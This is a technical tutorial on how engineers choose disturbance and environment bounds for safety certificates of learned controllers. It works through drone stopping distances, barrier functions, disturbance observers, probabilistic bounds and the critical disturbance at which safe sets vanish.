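# Choosing disturbance and environment assumptions for safety certificates of learned controllers

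## What a safety certificate promises and what it assumes

A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, that comes from training on data or from trial and error. Engineers use learned controllers to fly drones, control legged robots and keep cars at a distance from the traffic ahead. These controllers often perform well, but their inner workings are hard to inspect, and good performance in training does not show that the machine will stay out of danger. A safety certificate is a proof that the system never enters a forbidden state, such as a collision, provided that stated assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions concern disturbances, which are any differences between how the system really moves and what its model predicts. Others, the environment assumptions, limit what lies outside the controlled system, such as wind, road grip, sensor error or other people's behaviour.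 The choice of assumptions determines both how freely the system may act and whether the proof applies to the real machine.

### State, input, disturbance and the safe set

The state of a system is what one needs to know now to predict the next moment; for a drone in vertical flight, that is its height and speed. The control input is the controller's command, here the thrust. The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the motion as xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ), where the next state depends on the present state x, the input u and the disturbance w, and k counts time steps. The tutorial includes both model errors and outside forces in w, so a gust of wind and a wrong figure for the drone's mass go into the same term. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) measures w for a drone by subtracting the state that the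 model predicts with w set to zero from the state that actually follows.

The disturbance bound is the range of w that the certificate covers, and w need not be random. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) treats w as a fixed but unknown function of the state, which suits an effect like the cushion of air under a drone flying close to the ground.

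A system can satisfy every safety rule now and still be unable to avoid breaking one later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour toward a wall two feet away, which has not hit the wall but cannot brake in time. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy the rules now from the safe set, which contains the states from which the system can keep satisfying them forever. When there are disturbances, the safe set contains the states from which the system can do this against every disturbance within the assumed bound.

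A drone is descending at speed v. After offsetting gravity, its rotors can slow it by at most a = 4 m/s², and disturbances can accelerate it up or down by at most D. In the worst case, the disturbance pushes down at full strength for the whole manoeuvre, which leaves a − D for braking. If D is smaller than a, the drone needs a height of v²/(2(a − D)) to stop. For v = 2 m/s and D = 1.5 m/s², that is 4/(2 × 2.5) = 0.8 m, compared with 0.5 m if there were no disturbance. This is the ordinary stopping distance, which Hobbs and colleagues work out for a vehicle approaching an obstacle, with D subtracted from the braking deceleration. The safe set is every combination of height and speed in which the height is at least v²/(2(a − D)).

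### The certificate as an if-then statement

The drone's certificate is a conditional statement. If the disturbance never exceeds 1.5 m/s², and if the rotors deliver 4 m/s² of braking from the moment of the command, then a drone sinking at 2 m/s with at least 0.8 m below it can always stop in time. The mathematics proves that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true. Fisac and colleagues call this the fundamental limitation of any model-based safety analysis, since all its guarantees depend on the validity of the model. If an assumption is false, the drone may still stop in time, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think it will.

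A certificate usually depends on more assumptions than the disturbance bound. *SAFTER* (2026) describes a safety filter for a four-legged robot and states the limits of its theorem with unusual care. The theorem covers a simplified model of the robot's motion and the obstacles in the current laser scan. It does not cover hidden obstacles, moving obstacles missing from the model, arbitrary sensor noise or errors in how the legs follow commands. It also treats time as continuous, while the real filter recomputes ten times a second. That difference would matter for the example drone, which at 2 m/s sinks 0.2 m between updates, a quarter of its stopping height.

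The certainty of the conclusion also depends on whether the disturbance bound is known or estimated. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) derives one safety condition, an inequality that a robot arm's controller enforces in both cases. If the engineer knows in advance how fast the disturbance can change, the arm always stays in the safe set. If the engineer estimates that limit from data, the arm stays there with a chosen probability, and only if recent data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no statistical information.

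The assumption behind a safety certificate can be weaker than it looks. Traditionally, the disturbance bound had to hold at every state, or at least at every permitted one. Fisac and colleagues proved that it only has to hold along a single surface inside the safe set, for instance all the states in which the drone has exactly 0.2 m more than its stopping height. Applying the computed safe action there keeps the drone on the inner side of that surface, so a gust that exceeds the bound at 50 m does not invalidate the guarantee. However, the theorem does not show which surface meets this condition, or whether any does.

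An engineer can set D too high or too low. Suppose that real disturbances never exceed 1.5 m/s² but the certificate uses D = 3 m/s². The required height at 2 m/s rises to 2 m, so the drone has to brake or stay away from heights at which it could have stopped. This lost performance is called conservatism, and it also leaves a controller that is still learning less room to explore. If the certificate instead uses D = 1.5 m/s² and a downdraught of 2.5 m/s² arrives, the drone needs 1.33 m to stop but starts to brake at 0.8 m, and it hits the ground at about 1.3 m/s. In experiments by Fisac and colleagues, an unexpected fan could similarly drive a quadrotor into the ground. Setting D too high reduces performance on every flight, so somebody will probably complain about it, but setting D too low can go unnoticed through hundreds of calm flights.

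### Three kinds of certificate and where the bound enters

Three constructions dominate the literature: reachability value functions, barrier functions and predictive safety filters. They differ mainly in how they represent the safe set. *Data-Driven Safety Filters* (Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues) covers all three, and *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) offers a unified view of such methods.

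Reachability analysis computes every state that the system could reach under the assumed disturbances. In the version that Fisac and colleagues use, safety becomes a game. Each flight gets a score, the lowest value that some measure of distance from failure ever takes; for the drone, the lowest height. The controller picks inputs to raise the score, and an imaginary opponent picks disturbances to lower it. The value function V(x) is the score from state x when both play as well as possible, and the safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≥ 0. The bound enters as the list of moves open to the opponent. In the equation for V it appears in the term

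max over u, min over d within the bound, of ∇V(x) · f(x, u, d),

which is the rate at which V changes under the best input and the worst permitted disturbance. For the descending drone, V is just the height minus v²/(2(a − D)). At 1.2 m and 2 m/s it equals 0.4, so in the worst case the drone stops 0.4 m above the ground. The method finds the largest safe set, at least approximately, but Schoellig and colleagues note that its cost grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

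A barrier function is cheaper. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set, together with a limit on how fast h may fall. (Some authors flip the sign, among them Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, so it pays to check.) Without disturbances the limit is that h may fall no faster than γh, for some positive constant γ. As h approaches zero the permitted fall approaches zero too, and the state cannot cross the edge. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the version with a bound as

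∇h(x) · f̂(x, u) + γh(x) ≥ ‖∇h(x)‖ r.

Here f̂ is the motion the model predicts and r bounds the size of its error. An error of size r can lower the rate of change of h by at most the right-hand side, so the controller has to keep at least that much margin at every instant.

Hobbs and colleagues state the requirement a little differently, as an inequality that must hold for every disturbance in the set. Because the inequality is linear in the disturbance, checking the corners of a flat-sided set is enough, and the drone's set has only two, −D and D. If h is the height minus v²/(2(a − D)), the condition becomes a minimum braking command of a − γh(a − D)/v. With γ = 1 per second and v = 2 m/s, that is 3.5 m/s² at a height of 1.2 m and the full 4 m/s² at 0.8 m. If the engineer had assumed no disturbance, the minimum at 1.2 m would be only 2.6 m/s².

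At each step, a predictive safety filter plans a short backup trajectory instead of computing the safe set explicitly. The trajectory must end in a small region known to be safe, which for the drone is a hover. The filter passes the learned controller's command if such a plan would still exist afterward, and otherwise changes the command as little as possible. It uses the disturbance bound to tighten the constraints on the plan, so that the real trajectory still satisfies the original constraints when disturbances push it off the plan. Stopping the drone from 2 m/s takes 0.5 m without disturbances and 0.8 m in the worst case, so a plan that brakes at full strength must end at least 0.3 m above the ground.

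### A filter around the controller, or a proof about the controller

None of these constructions requires information about the neural network. They can all serve as a safety filter, a supervisor that overrides the learned controller only when safety requires it. Fisac and colleagues give the simplest rule, which applies the learned controller's proposed action while V(x) is positive and the computed safe action otherwise.

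Aircraft already use such filters. Hobbs and colleagues recount how, in May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic ground-collision system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system was supervising a human pilot, whose behavior nobody had verified. Filters are attractive for neural networks because they can likewise supervise a controller that nobody has verified. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) argues for them because data-driven methods often offer few formal guarantees. An overview table by Schoellig and colleagues lists the guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning, which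 trains a controller by trial and error without a model of the system, as "none intrinsic".

The other route is to prove something about the learned controller itself. Dawson and colleagues survey methods that train a controller and a certificate together, with the certificate often a neural network too. The proof then covers the closed loop, meaning the system as driven by this particular controller. It still needs a disturbance assumption, because the closed loop includes a model of the physical system. The certificate can shape the training, so that the controller learns to be safe instead of relying on a supervisor to stop it. But the proof applies only to that controller, so a retrained network needs a new proof. Hobbs and colleagues say a main advantage of filters is that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This is true of the filter's logic, but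 whether it is true of the bound inside the filter depends on where the bound came from.

### What learning adds

Every model has some error, whether an engineer derived it from physics or fitted it to data. But with a fitted model, there may be no physical argument that limits the error outside the range of the data. The error depends on the state and input, and the controller largely determines which states and inputs occur. Error data therefore describe the system under the controller that was running during data collection.

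Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that a certificate for one run needs the error to stay within r only along the path the system actually takes. Recorded runs provide errors of this kind. Conformal prediction, a method that turns past errors into a bound that holds with a chosen probability, can then supply r, provided that new errors statistically resemble the old ones. But the controller depends on r and affects which path the system takes, so the errors in new runs may differ from the recorded ones.

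Their counterexample, which can be checked by hand, has a single state x that must stay at or above zero. In the model, x changes at the rate u, but in the real system it changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so every command moves x in the wrong direction. The first controller always commands −0.3, which makes x rise, and every two-second run is safe. The model error stays below about 1.34 in 90 per cent of these runs, so r = 1.34 appears to be a sound bound. A barrier-function controller with that r and γ = 0.5 then commands a positive input to raise x, but x falls. With probability one, the error exceeds r and the system leaves the safe set. The bound's coverage drops from 90 per cent to zero even though only the controller changed. This is an extreme case, and a sensible engineer would notice that the model has the sign of the control wrong.

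Retraining the network can cause such a shift, but so can changing the safety filter or switching one on for the first time. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, keeps the learned controller fixed and warns that changing the filter alone alters the distribution of driving episodes, so fresh calibration or another bound is needed. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), on robots that act on camera images and spoken or written instructions, points out that each override moves the robot towards states that its training demonstrations may not contain.

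This does not affect a bound that holds for every state and input in the range of use, because it does not matter which of them the controller visits. But it can affect a bound that comes from recorded runs, so an assessor who finds D = 1.5 m/s² in the drone's certificate needs to know where the figure came from and, if it came from flight logs, which versions of the controller and filter were used on those flights.

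## Listing what can deviate and choosing the form of the bound

A figure such as D = 1.5 m/s² has to cover every way the real drone departs from its model. The first step is therefore to list those departures, before any measurement. The next is to choose the form of the bound for each one, since a single maximum is only one option and can be a poor choice.

### The inventory of deviations

Dawson and colleagues list the effects that can undo a controller's guarantees when it moves from simulation to hardware: errors in estimating the state, update rate and delay, outside forces, unmodelled dynamics and actuator limits. The list should also include other agents, which may move in ways the model does not predict, and possible errors in the certificate itself if it is a neural network.

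These deviations enter the equations in different ways. Wind pushes on the drone whatever the rotors are doing, so a limit in m/s² describes it well. The effect of a mass error grows in proportion to the commanded thrust. To brake at 4 m/s² while offsetting gravity, the rotors must supply 13.8 m/s². If the drone is 5 per cent heavier than its model, its acceleration from the rotors falls short by 0.66 m/s² at full thrust, but by only 0.47 m/s² in a hover. A weak battery has a similar effect, and it also reduces the braking that the certificate is based on.

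Sensor errors make the controller act on the wrong state rather than push the drone. Suppose the speed reading can be 0.2 m/s too low and the height reading 0.1 m too high. A drone that reads 2 m/s may then be sinking at 2.2 m/s, which takes 0.97 m to stop, so the altimeter has to show at least 1.07 m instead of the 0.8 m needed with exact readings. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) runs the certificate on the estimated state and treats sensor error as a disturbance on that estimate. The disturbance is at most a constant times the gap between measured and predicted sensor readings, and the engineer has to find the constant in advance.

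Delay also needs its own entry in the list. If braking starts 0.1 s late, the example drone first sinks 0.21 m and the worst disturbance speeds it up to 2.15 m/s, so it needs 1.13 m in all to stop. An engineer could cover the delay with a larger D, but the value needed depends on speed. It is 2.2 m/s² at 2 m/s and 2.7 m/s² at 1 m/s. In *LEAP-CBF*, Yu and Fan (2026) simulated six vehicles swapping places with a lag between command and acceleration that was absent during training. A learned filter trained against a constant disturbance bound coped with moderate lag, but its results got sharply worse as the lag grew.

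The error of a learned certificate does not belong in D, because no bound on the wind can correct a wrong certificate. An engineer can check the certificate's condition on a grid of states, with enough margin to cover the gaps between grid points, but the number of points grows rapidly as state variables are added. Dawson and colleagues reported in 2022 that exact solvers could handle only networks with fewer than 200 neurons.

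Some entries overlap. For a robot arm, *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* combines model error, friction, payload changes and contact with people into one lumped disturbance. When the experimenters computed this disturbance from measured accelerations, it was noisier than the force they had injected, partly because it included measurement noise. Deriving D from such a signal and then adding a separate allowance for friction counts the friction twice.

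An assessor can also start from what a proof leaves out. Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, lists four effects that the proof excludes except where they fit its description of model error: uncertainty in how strongly the input acts, measurement noise, sampling effects, and the error from replacing a nonlinear system with a linear model. Every entry in the inventory should appear either in an assumption or in a list of exclusions like this one.

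### One constant set, or a budget

The simplest form is a fixed set that applies at every moment, such as the bound |w| ≤ D used for the drone so far, and its guarantee always holds. The engineer needs only the worst value of w over the whole operating domain, the stated conditions in which the system may be used.

The worst value of a disturbance may occur in only one place, such as the downdraught beside a tall building. *From Space to Time* (2025) points out that a certificate that assumes this value everywhere can then be very conservative. Unbounded noise has no worst value. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that worst-case methods do not apply to such noise, and that they are overly conservative when nobody can estimate a disturbance's limits tightly.

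A constant set also allows the worst value to last forever. So and colleagues limit the total instead:

∫ |w| dt < B.

Suppose a gust pushes the drone down at 5 m/s² for a tenth of a second. A constant set would need D = 5 m/s², which exceeds the 4 m/s² at which the rotors can brake, so no safe set would remain. But the gust adds only 0.5 m/s to the sinking speed. With a budget of B = 0.5 m/s, the worst case is that all of it arrives at once, raising the sinking speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s. The drone then stops within 2.5²/(2 × 4) = 0.78 m.

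The weakness of a budget is that it never refills, so a steady disturbance of 0.05 m/s² uses up 0.5 m/s in ten seconds. For a filter that switches to a backup controller at the edge of the certified set, So and colleagues' proof only needs the effort spent since the last crossing of that edge to stay below B, so a separate budget for each emergency would be enough. In their simulated crowd, where pedestrians moved at 0.9 m/s and the robot at no more than 0.6 m/s, filters with small constant bounds gave too little protection and filters with large ones delayed the robot. The budget filter achieved a better trade-off, but it used a learned approximation of the certificate, and the theorem covers only the exact certificate.

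### A set that depends on the state

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2017), in *Scalable synthesis of safety certificates from data with application to learning-based control*, give a small example of how much a constant set can throw away. A single state x changes at the rate

x′ = x + d(x) + u,

and both x and the input u must stay between −2 and 2. The term d(x) is really −x³. The engineer does not know this formula but has noise-free measurements of d(x) across the permitted range, and the largest has size 8.

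A constant set keeps only the bound 8, so the model becomes x′ = x + w + u with |w| ≤ 8. For an interval to be safe, the controller must be able to stop x from rising at the upper end, b. In the worst case w is 8, and the strongest opposing input is −2, which gives x′ = b + 8 − 2 = b + 6. This is positive for every b in the permitted range, so the disturbance can always push x above b, and there is no safe set.

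Now suppose the engineer records where each measurement was taken. At x = 2 the unknown term is −8, so x′ = 2 − 8 + u = u − 6. Even with u = 2 this is −4, so x moves back inside. By symmetry, x also moves back inside at x = −2. The whole range from −2 to 2 is therefore safe for any input within the controller's limits. The constant set included outward pushes at the edges, where the unknown term always pushes inward.

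Most of the gain comes from knowing the direction of the term. If the engineer recorded only its size at each state, the assumption would be |w| ≤ |x|³. The controller could then keep the state from exceeding the upper end b only if b + b³ − 2 ≤ 0, or b ≤ 1, and the safe set would shrink to [−1, 1].

In general, this form restricts w to a set W(x), for instance the values within r(x) of a predicted value μ(x). It also gives a guarantee that always holds, but it requires knowing how the disturbance behaves between measurements. That knowledge usually comes from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. On this range −x³ has a Lipschitz constant of 12. If the nearest measurement to x = 2 were at 1.9, where the term is −6.86, the term at 2 could be at most −6.86 + 12 × 0.1 = −5.66. With no input, x would still move inward at a rate of at least 3.66.

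The Lipschitz constant is an assumption too. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest estimating it as twice the steepest slope between any two measurements, which is sensible but can be too low if the function changes sharply where there are no measurements. Their method also needs dense data, and the safe set cannot extend much beyond them. As an alternative, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a function and its uncertainty. This lets the safe set extend further beyond the data, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the model's assumptions about the function are right.

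A state-dependent set also fails if the same state can come with different disturbances. The cushion of air near the ground depends mainly on the drone's height and thrust, so measurements from one flight help to predict the next. A passing gust can hit the drone on one flight and not the next, even at the same height and thrust, so earlier measurements at that state don't help to predict it.

### A limit on the rate of change, with a disturbance observer

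If a disturbance changes slowly, the controller can estimate it in flight and correct for it. A disturbance observer does this by running the model alongside the real system. When a drone sinks faster than the model predicts, the observer counts the difference as a downward disturbance and raises its estimate. In *Disturbance Observers for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), the estimate d̂ moves toward the true disturbance d at the rate λ(d − d̂), where the engineer chooses the gain λ.

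The certificate then has to allow for the estimation error, d − d̂, instead of the whole disturbance. If the disturbance never exceeds δ and never changes faster than ν, van Wijk and colleagues prove that

|d − d̂| ≤ δe^(−λt) + (ν/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The first term is the error from not knowing the initial disturbance, and it decays over time. The second is the error from the observer lagging behind a changing disturbance. For the drone, with δ = 1.5 m/s², ν = 1 m/s³ and λ = 5 per second, the bound on the error starts at 1.5 m/s², falls to 0.31 m/s² after half a second and settles at 0.2 m/s². *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same formula for the settled value, the maximum rate divided by the gain, for an aircraft with a learned controller.

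The stopping formula can't use D = 0.2 m/s² directly, because the wind can change while the drone brakes. Van Wijk and colleagues show that the error in an estimate can grow by up to ντ over τ seconds. If the observer estimates zero disturbance, the drone needs 0.55 m to stop from 2 m/s, compared with 0.8 m under the constant bound. If it estimates a downdraught of 1.3 m/s², the drone needs almost the full 0.8 m, so the observer helps most in calm air. In their simulations, a filter with an observer kept a quadrotor above its minimum height after the operator's signal was lost. In a simpler system, a filter with an observer also allowed higher speeds than a worst-case filter, while a filter that ignored the disturbance broke the limit.

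The estimate is not safe to use without the error bound. In the robot-arm experiments, the arm had to stay on one side of an invisible wall. It crossed the wall under an ordinary filter, and also when the filter treated the observer's estimate as exact. It did not cross when the filter included a bound on the estimation error.

This form gives a guarantee that holds always, provided that the limits on size and rate are true. Fikri names three sources for the rate limit: prior knowledge of the disturbance, physical limits on how fast it can change, and identification from earlier data. The guarantee can fail in several ways:

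- A sudden gust breaks the rate limit. *Enhancing Robustness of Control Barrier Function* (2025) relies less on this limit by replacing the error bound with a term that grows as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and *Disturbance rejection control barrier functions* (2025) allows disturbances that jump.
- The observer may not have settled. The proof in *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) starts only once the estimation error has fallen below its limit.
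- The observer may run too slowly. In *Unified Disturbance Aware Safe Kinematic Control for Closed-Architecture Robots* (2025), the error bound is proportional to the time between samples, which was 1 ms in the experiments.
- The sensors may be poor. Van Wijk and colleagues' observer assumes that the state is known perfectly.

Model error can also break the assumed limit on how fast the disturbance changes. When the drone that is 5 per cent too heavy goes from hover to full thrust, as it does at the start of an emergency stop, the error in its acceleration rises by 0.19 m/s². If the rotors take 0.05 s to spin up, that is a rate of 3.8 m/s³, nearly four times the limit. Fikri avoids this by bounding model error separately. The settled error then has two parts, ν/λ from the changing disturbance and a constant times the bound on model error. A higher gain reduces only the ν/λ part.

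### A range of parameters

If the engineer trusts the equations but not the numbers in them, the assumption can be x′ = f(x, u, θ), with the parameters θ in a stated range. For the drone, θ might be a mass within 5 per cent of the nominal value. The guarantee always holds for every value in the range. This assumption can be much less cautious than a constant set, which would allow the drone's mass to change from one instant to the next even though its real mass is fixed.

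As with a flat-sided disturbance set, checking the corners is enough if the safety condition is linear in the uncertain quantities. Fikri simulated a two-wheeled balancing robot at all 16 extremes of its model uncertainty, and it stayed safe in each. The robot used up to 1.173 of the 1.18 N·m of torque available, so little was left for any deviation missing from the inventory.

A controller can also narrow the range as it runs, by adapting to what it observes. The system has to be safe while it is still learning, so *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) includes both the tracking error and the remaining parameter mismatch in the safety condition. The form fails if the parameter changes after the controller has learned it, as when a drone drops its parcel, or if the equations have the wrong structure. In the robot-arm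 experiments, a half-full water bottle attached to the arm changed the arm's inertia, and the water then kept sloshing, which no fixed mass can describe.

### A probability distribution, or a family of them

Some disturbances have no firm maximum, or one so rare and so large that the system could not operate if it had to withstand it. The assumption can then be that w follows a probability distribution P. The guarantee becomes

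Pr(the system stays safe for the next N steps) ≥ 1 − ε.

A probability of exceeding the bound is of little use without a time horizon. If each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound, independently of the others, a drone that takes ten steps a second has a 45 per cent chance of at least one exceedance in a minute, though not every exceedance causes a crash. Some reinforcement learning methods give even weaker guarantees. Schoellig and colleagues describe formulations that limit only the expected total cost of violations, which permits a rare disaster if the average is low enough.

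The engineer has to know at least part of P. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions* needs only the quantiles of P, the levels that the disturbance stays below with given probabilities. Many methods also assume that disturbances at different steps are independent, which is often false for wind. During a stop that lasts eight steps, independent pushes partly cancel, and the standard deviation of their average is about 2.8 times smaller than that of a single push, but a one-second downdraught pushes the same way in all eight steps, so there is no such cancellation.

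An engineer who does not trust any single distribution can assume that P belongs to a family and require the guarantee to hold for every member. This protects against a wrong choice of P, but a large family can require a much larger disturbance bound. Suppose that the downward disturbance on the drone has mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 m/s². If it follows a normal distribution, it stays below 1.16 m/s² with 99 per cent probability. If the engineer assumes only the mean and standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of 4.97 m/s² for the same probability. The rotors cannot counter a disturbance that large, so no safe set exists for the larger family.

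### A rule about behaviour

For people and other machines, the natural assumption is a rule that limits the other agent's action to a set A(x), which depends on the situation. For example, we might assume that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s². Such rules can come from physics, law or observed habits. The guarantee always holds if every agent follows the rule, but no longer applies if one breaks it. Choosing these rules for drivers, pilots and pedestrians is a separate problem.

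A rule can also predict behavior completely. Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a convoy of five cars, two of which the safety controller could not command. They assumed that these two cars' accelerations were fixed but unknown functions of their speed and the gap to the car ahead, and learned the functions from data. This assumption suits an automatic cruise controller better than a human driver, who may also brake for other reasons, such as a deer on the road.

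### Matching the form to the situation

A certificate can combine several forms of bound. The drone's certificate might use a range for the mass, a fixed allowance for delay and an observer for the wind. If any of these bounds holds only with some probability, so does the certificate's conclusion. The choice of form for each item on the list depends mainly on what the engineer can support with evidence.

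| Situation | Form | Guarantee if the assumption holds | What must be known | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little is known beyond a worst case | Constant set, \|w\| ≤ D | Always | The maximum over the operating domain | One larger disturbance; heavy conservatism if the maximum is local or brief |
| Short, strong pushes | Budget, ∫\|w\| dt < B | Until the budget runs out | The total effort of the disturbance | A weak disturbance that lasts |
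| Errors that recur at the same state, such as drag or ground effect | State-dependent set, w ∈ W(x) | Always; with a probability if a statistical model supplies the set | Dense data and a limit on change between data points | Sharp changes between measurements; disturbances that vary with time |
| Slowly changing wind or load, with fast and accurate sensors | Rate limit with an observer | Always, with a wider margin until the observer settles | Maximum size and rate of change | Sudden gusts; sensor noise; model error that jumps with the command |
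| Trusted equations with uncertain mass or friction | Parameter range, θ ∈ Θ | Always | The structure of the equations and the limits of each parameter | Wrong structure; a parameter that changes during operation |
| Noise without a firm maximum, and plenty of representative data | Probability distribution, w ~ P | With a probability over a stated horizon | The distribution or its quantiles, and how disturbances depend on each other over time | Wrong tails; gusts treated as independent |
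| The same, but with doubts about the distribution | Family of distributions | With a probability, for every member of the family | Facts that all members share, such as mean and variance | The true distribution lies outside the family; a large family leaves no safe set |
| People, vehicles and other robots | Behaviour rule, action ∈ A(x) | Always, while everyone complies | Physical limits, laws or habits | Somebody breaks the rule |

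## Working out how much deviation the system can withstand

Whatever form the bound takes, the engineer has to choose its size. Measurements show how large a disturbance the certificate has to cover. The safety requirement and the machine determine the largest disturbance under which the requirement can still hold, and the engineer can work this out without flight data. It makes sense to find this limit first, because it shows how accurate the measurements must be and sometimes shows that the task is impossible as it stands.

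### What a larger bound costs

A drone sinking at speed v needs a height of v²/(2(a − D)) to stop, where a = 4 m/s² is its braking deceleration without disturbance and D is the assumed bound on the disturbance acceleration. At a sinking speed of 2 m/s, the required height grows slowly with D at first and then steeply, from 0.5 m at D = 0 to 0.67 m at 1 m/s², 1 m at 2 m/s² and 2 m at 3 m/s².

| Bound D (m/s²) | Height needed to stop (m) | Extra height if D rises by another 0.1 m/s² (cm) |
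|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 22 |
| 3.5 | 4.0 | 100 |

Covering disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² adds 0.3 m to the height the drone needs to stop, compared with covering none. Going from 3 to 3.5 m/s² adds another 2 m, and at 4 m/s² the drone cannot stop from any height. Rounding the bound up "to be safe" can therefore ground the drone when the bound is near the bottom of the table, though it makes little difference near the top.

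Rounding the disturbance bound down can cause a crash. Suppose the certificate uses D = 0.5 m/s² but the real disturbance is 1.5 m/s². The drone starts to brake at 0.57 m and slows at 2.5 m/s² instead of the 3.5 m/s² assumed in the certificate. It hits the ground at √(4 − 2 × 2.5 × 0.57), or about 1.1 m/s. To avoid the crash, it would have had to start braking 23 cm higher.

A task usually fixes the height H and the speed v, which leaves the disturbance as the unknown. Solving the stopping formula for D gives

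D ≤ a − v²/(2H).

If the drone may descend at 2 m/s until it is 1 m above the ground, it can withstand disturbances of up to 4 − 2 = 2 m/s². This bound is the weakest assumption that still guarantees the requirement, meaning that it rules out the fewest disturbances. Any larger bound would include a disturbance that drives the drone into the ground. The bound depends heavily on the task. At the same height, the drone can withstand only 0.9 m/s² if it descends at 2.5 m/s, and 3.5 m/s² if it descends at 1 m/s.

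### Where the safe set disappears

For the drone, a larger bound pushes the safe set upwards but does not destroy it until D reaches 4 m/s². An unstable system, in which a small deviation grows by itself, can lose its whole safe set at once. Suppose that x measures how far a balancing robot has tipped, in some convenient unit, and that it changes at each time step according to

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w,

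where x⁺ is the next value. Without control, the tilt grows by 20 per cent a step. The correction u lies between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w between −W and W. The controller knows x when it chooses u, but not w.

An interval from −b to b is safe if the controller can keep x inside it whatever w does. The hardest place is the edge. At x = b the strongest correction is −1 and the worst disturbance is W, so the condition is

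1.2b − 1 + W ≤ b, or b ≤ (1 − W)/0.2.

The largest safe interval therefore has a half-width of 4 when W = 0.2, 2.5 when W = 0.5 and 1 when W = 0.8, so it shrinks steadily over this range.

The interval must also reach at least W on each side, because the next disturbance can tip the robot by W even if the controller brings it exactly upright. Both conditions can hold only if W ≤ (1 − W)/0.2, which means W ≤ 1/1.2, or about 0.83. At that value the interval's half-width is still about 0.83, but for any larger W no safe interval exists.

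With W = 0.85, for instance, the edge condition alone would still permit a half-width of 0.75, but a disturbance can tip the robot from x = 0 to 0.85. This grows to 1.02, the strongest correction brings it back to 0.02, and the next disturbance takes it to 0.87. The next two steps can take it to 0.89 and then 0.92, and the robot eventually falls. The controller needs to undo each disturbance completely before the next one arrives, and by then the disturbance has grown by a factor of 1.2.

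An engineer who computes the safe set only at the chosen bound will not know how small an increase in the disturbance would make the set vanish. At W = 0.8 the robot has a usable interval with a half-width of 1, but an error of 5 per cent in the measured disturbance is enough to eliminate it. It is therefore worth also calculating the critical disturbance, the size at which the safe set vanishes.

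### A limit that holds for every controller

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, generalise this calculation to linear systems with any number of state variables, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w. They take a disturbance set of fixed shape, multiply its size by α, and derive values of α above which no controller can keep the state within its limits. The key step is to look at the system along particular directions, given by the eigenvectors of the transpose of A. Along such a direction the system behaves like the balancing robot, with some factor λ (an eigenvalue) in place of 1.2. If λ is a real number of at least 1, no controller can succeed once

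α > (1/λ) × (reach of the input) / (reach of the disturbance when α = 1).

The reach of a set is how far it extends in the direction being considered. For the balancing robot both reaches are 1, and the formula again gives 1/1.2. The formula applies only if the permitted range of states is wide enough compared with the input's reach. If the limits are asymmetric, the engineer evaluates the formula in both directions and uses the larger value.

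The permitted range of states does not appear in this limit. Letting the robot tip further before calling it a failure would not help it withstand larger disturbances. For a stable direction, where λ lies between 0 and 1, the range does matter:

α > ((1 − λ) × (reach of the permitted states) + (reach of the input)) / (reach of the disturbance when α = 1).

If λ = 0.8 and the input and the disturbance both have a reach of 1, the largest α the system can withstand is 2 when x must stay within 5 of the centre, and 3 when x must stay within 10. Relaxing the requirement on x therefore lets a stable system withstand a larger α, but it doesn't help an unstable one.

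One of the worked examples has two unstable directions, with factors of 1.2 and −1.5. The slower instability sets the limit. The values that Trodden and colleagues tabulate give a limit of 0.29 for the slower direction and about 0.53 for the faster one, because the input has little effect along the slower direction. Its reach there is between 0.22 and 0.44, compared with 1.29 for the disturbance. Another example has the drone's structure, in which a push changes the speed and the speed changes the position, and the disturbance acts where the input does. The formula then gives α = 1, so no controller can cope with a disturbance stronger than its own input. For the drone, that limit is D = 4 m/s².

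A disturbance can defeat the controller just by pushing outwards at full strength at every step. This needs little more than 1/λ of the input's strength, whereas cancelling the input would take a disturbance as strong as the input.

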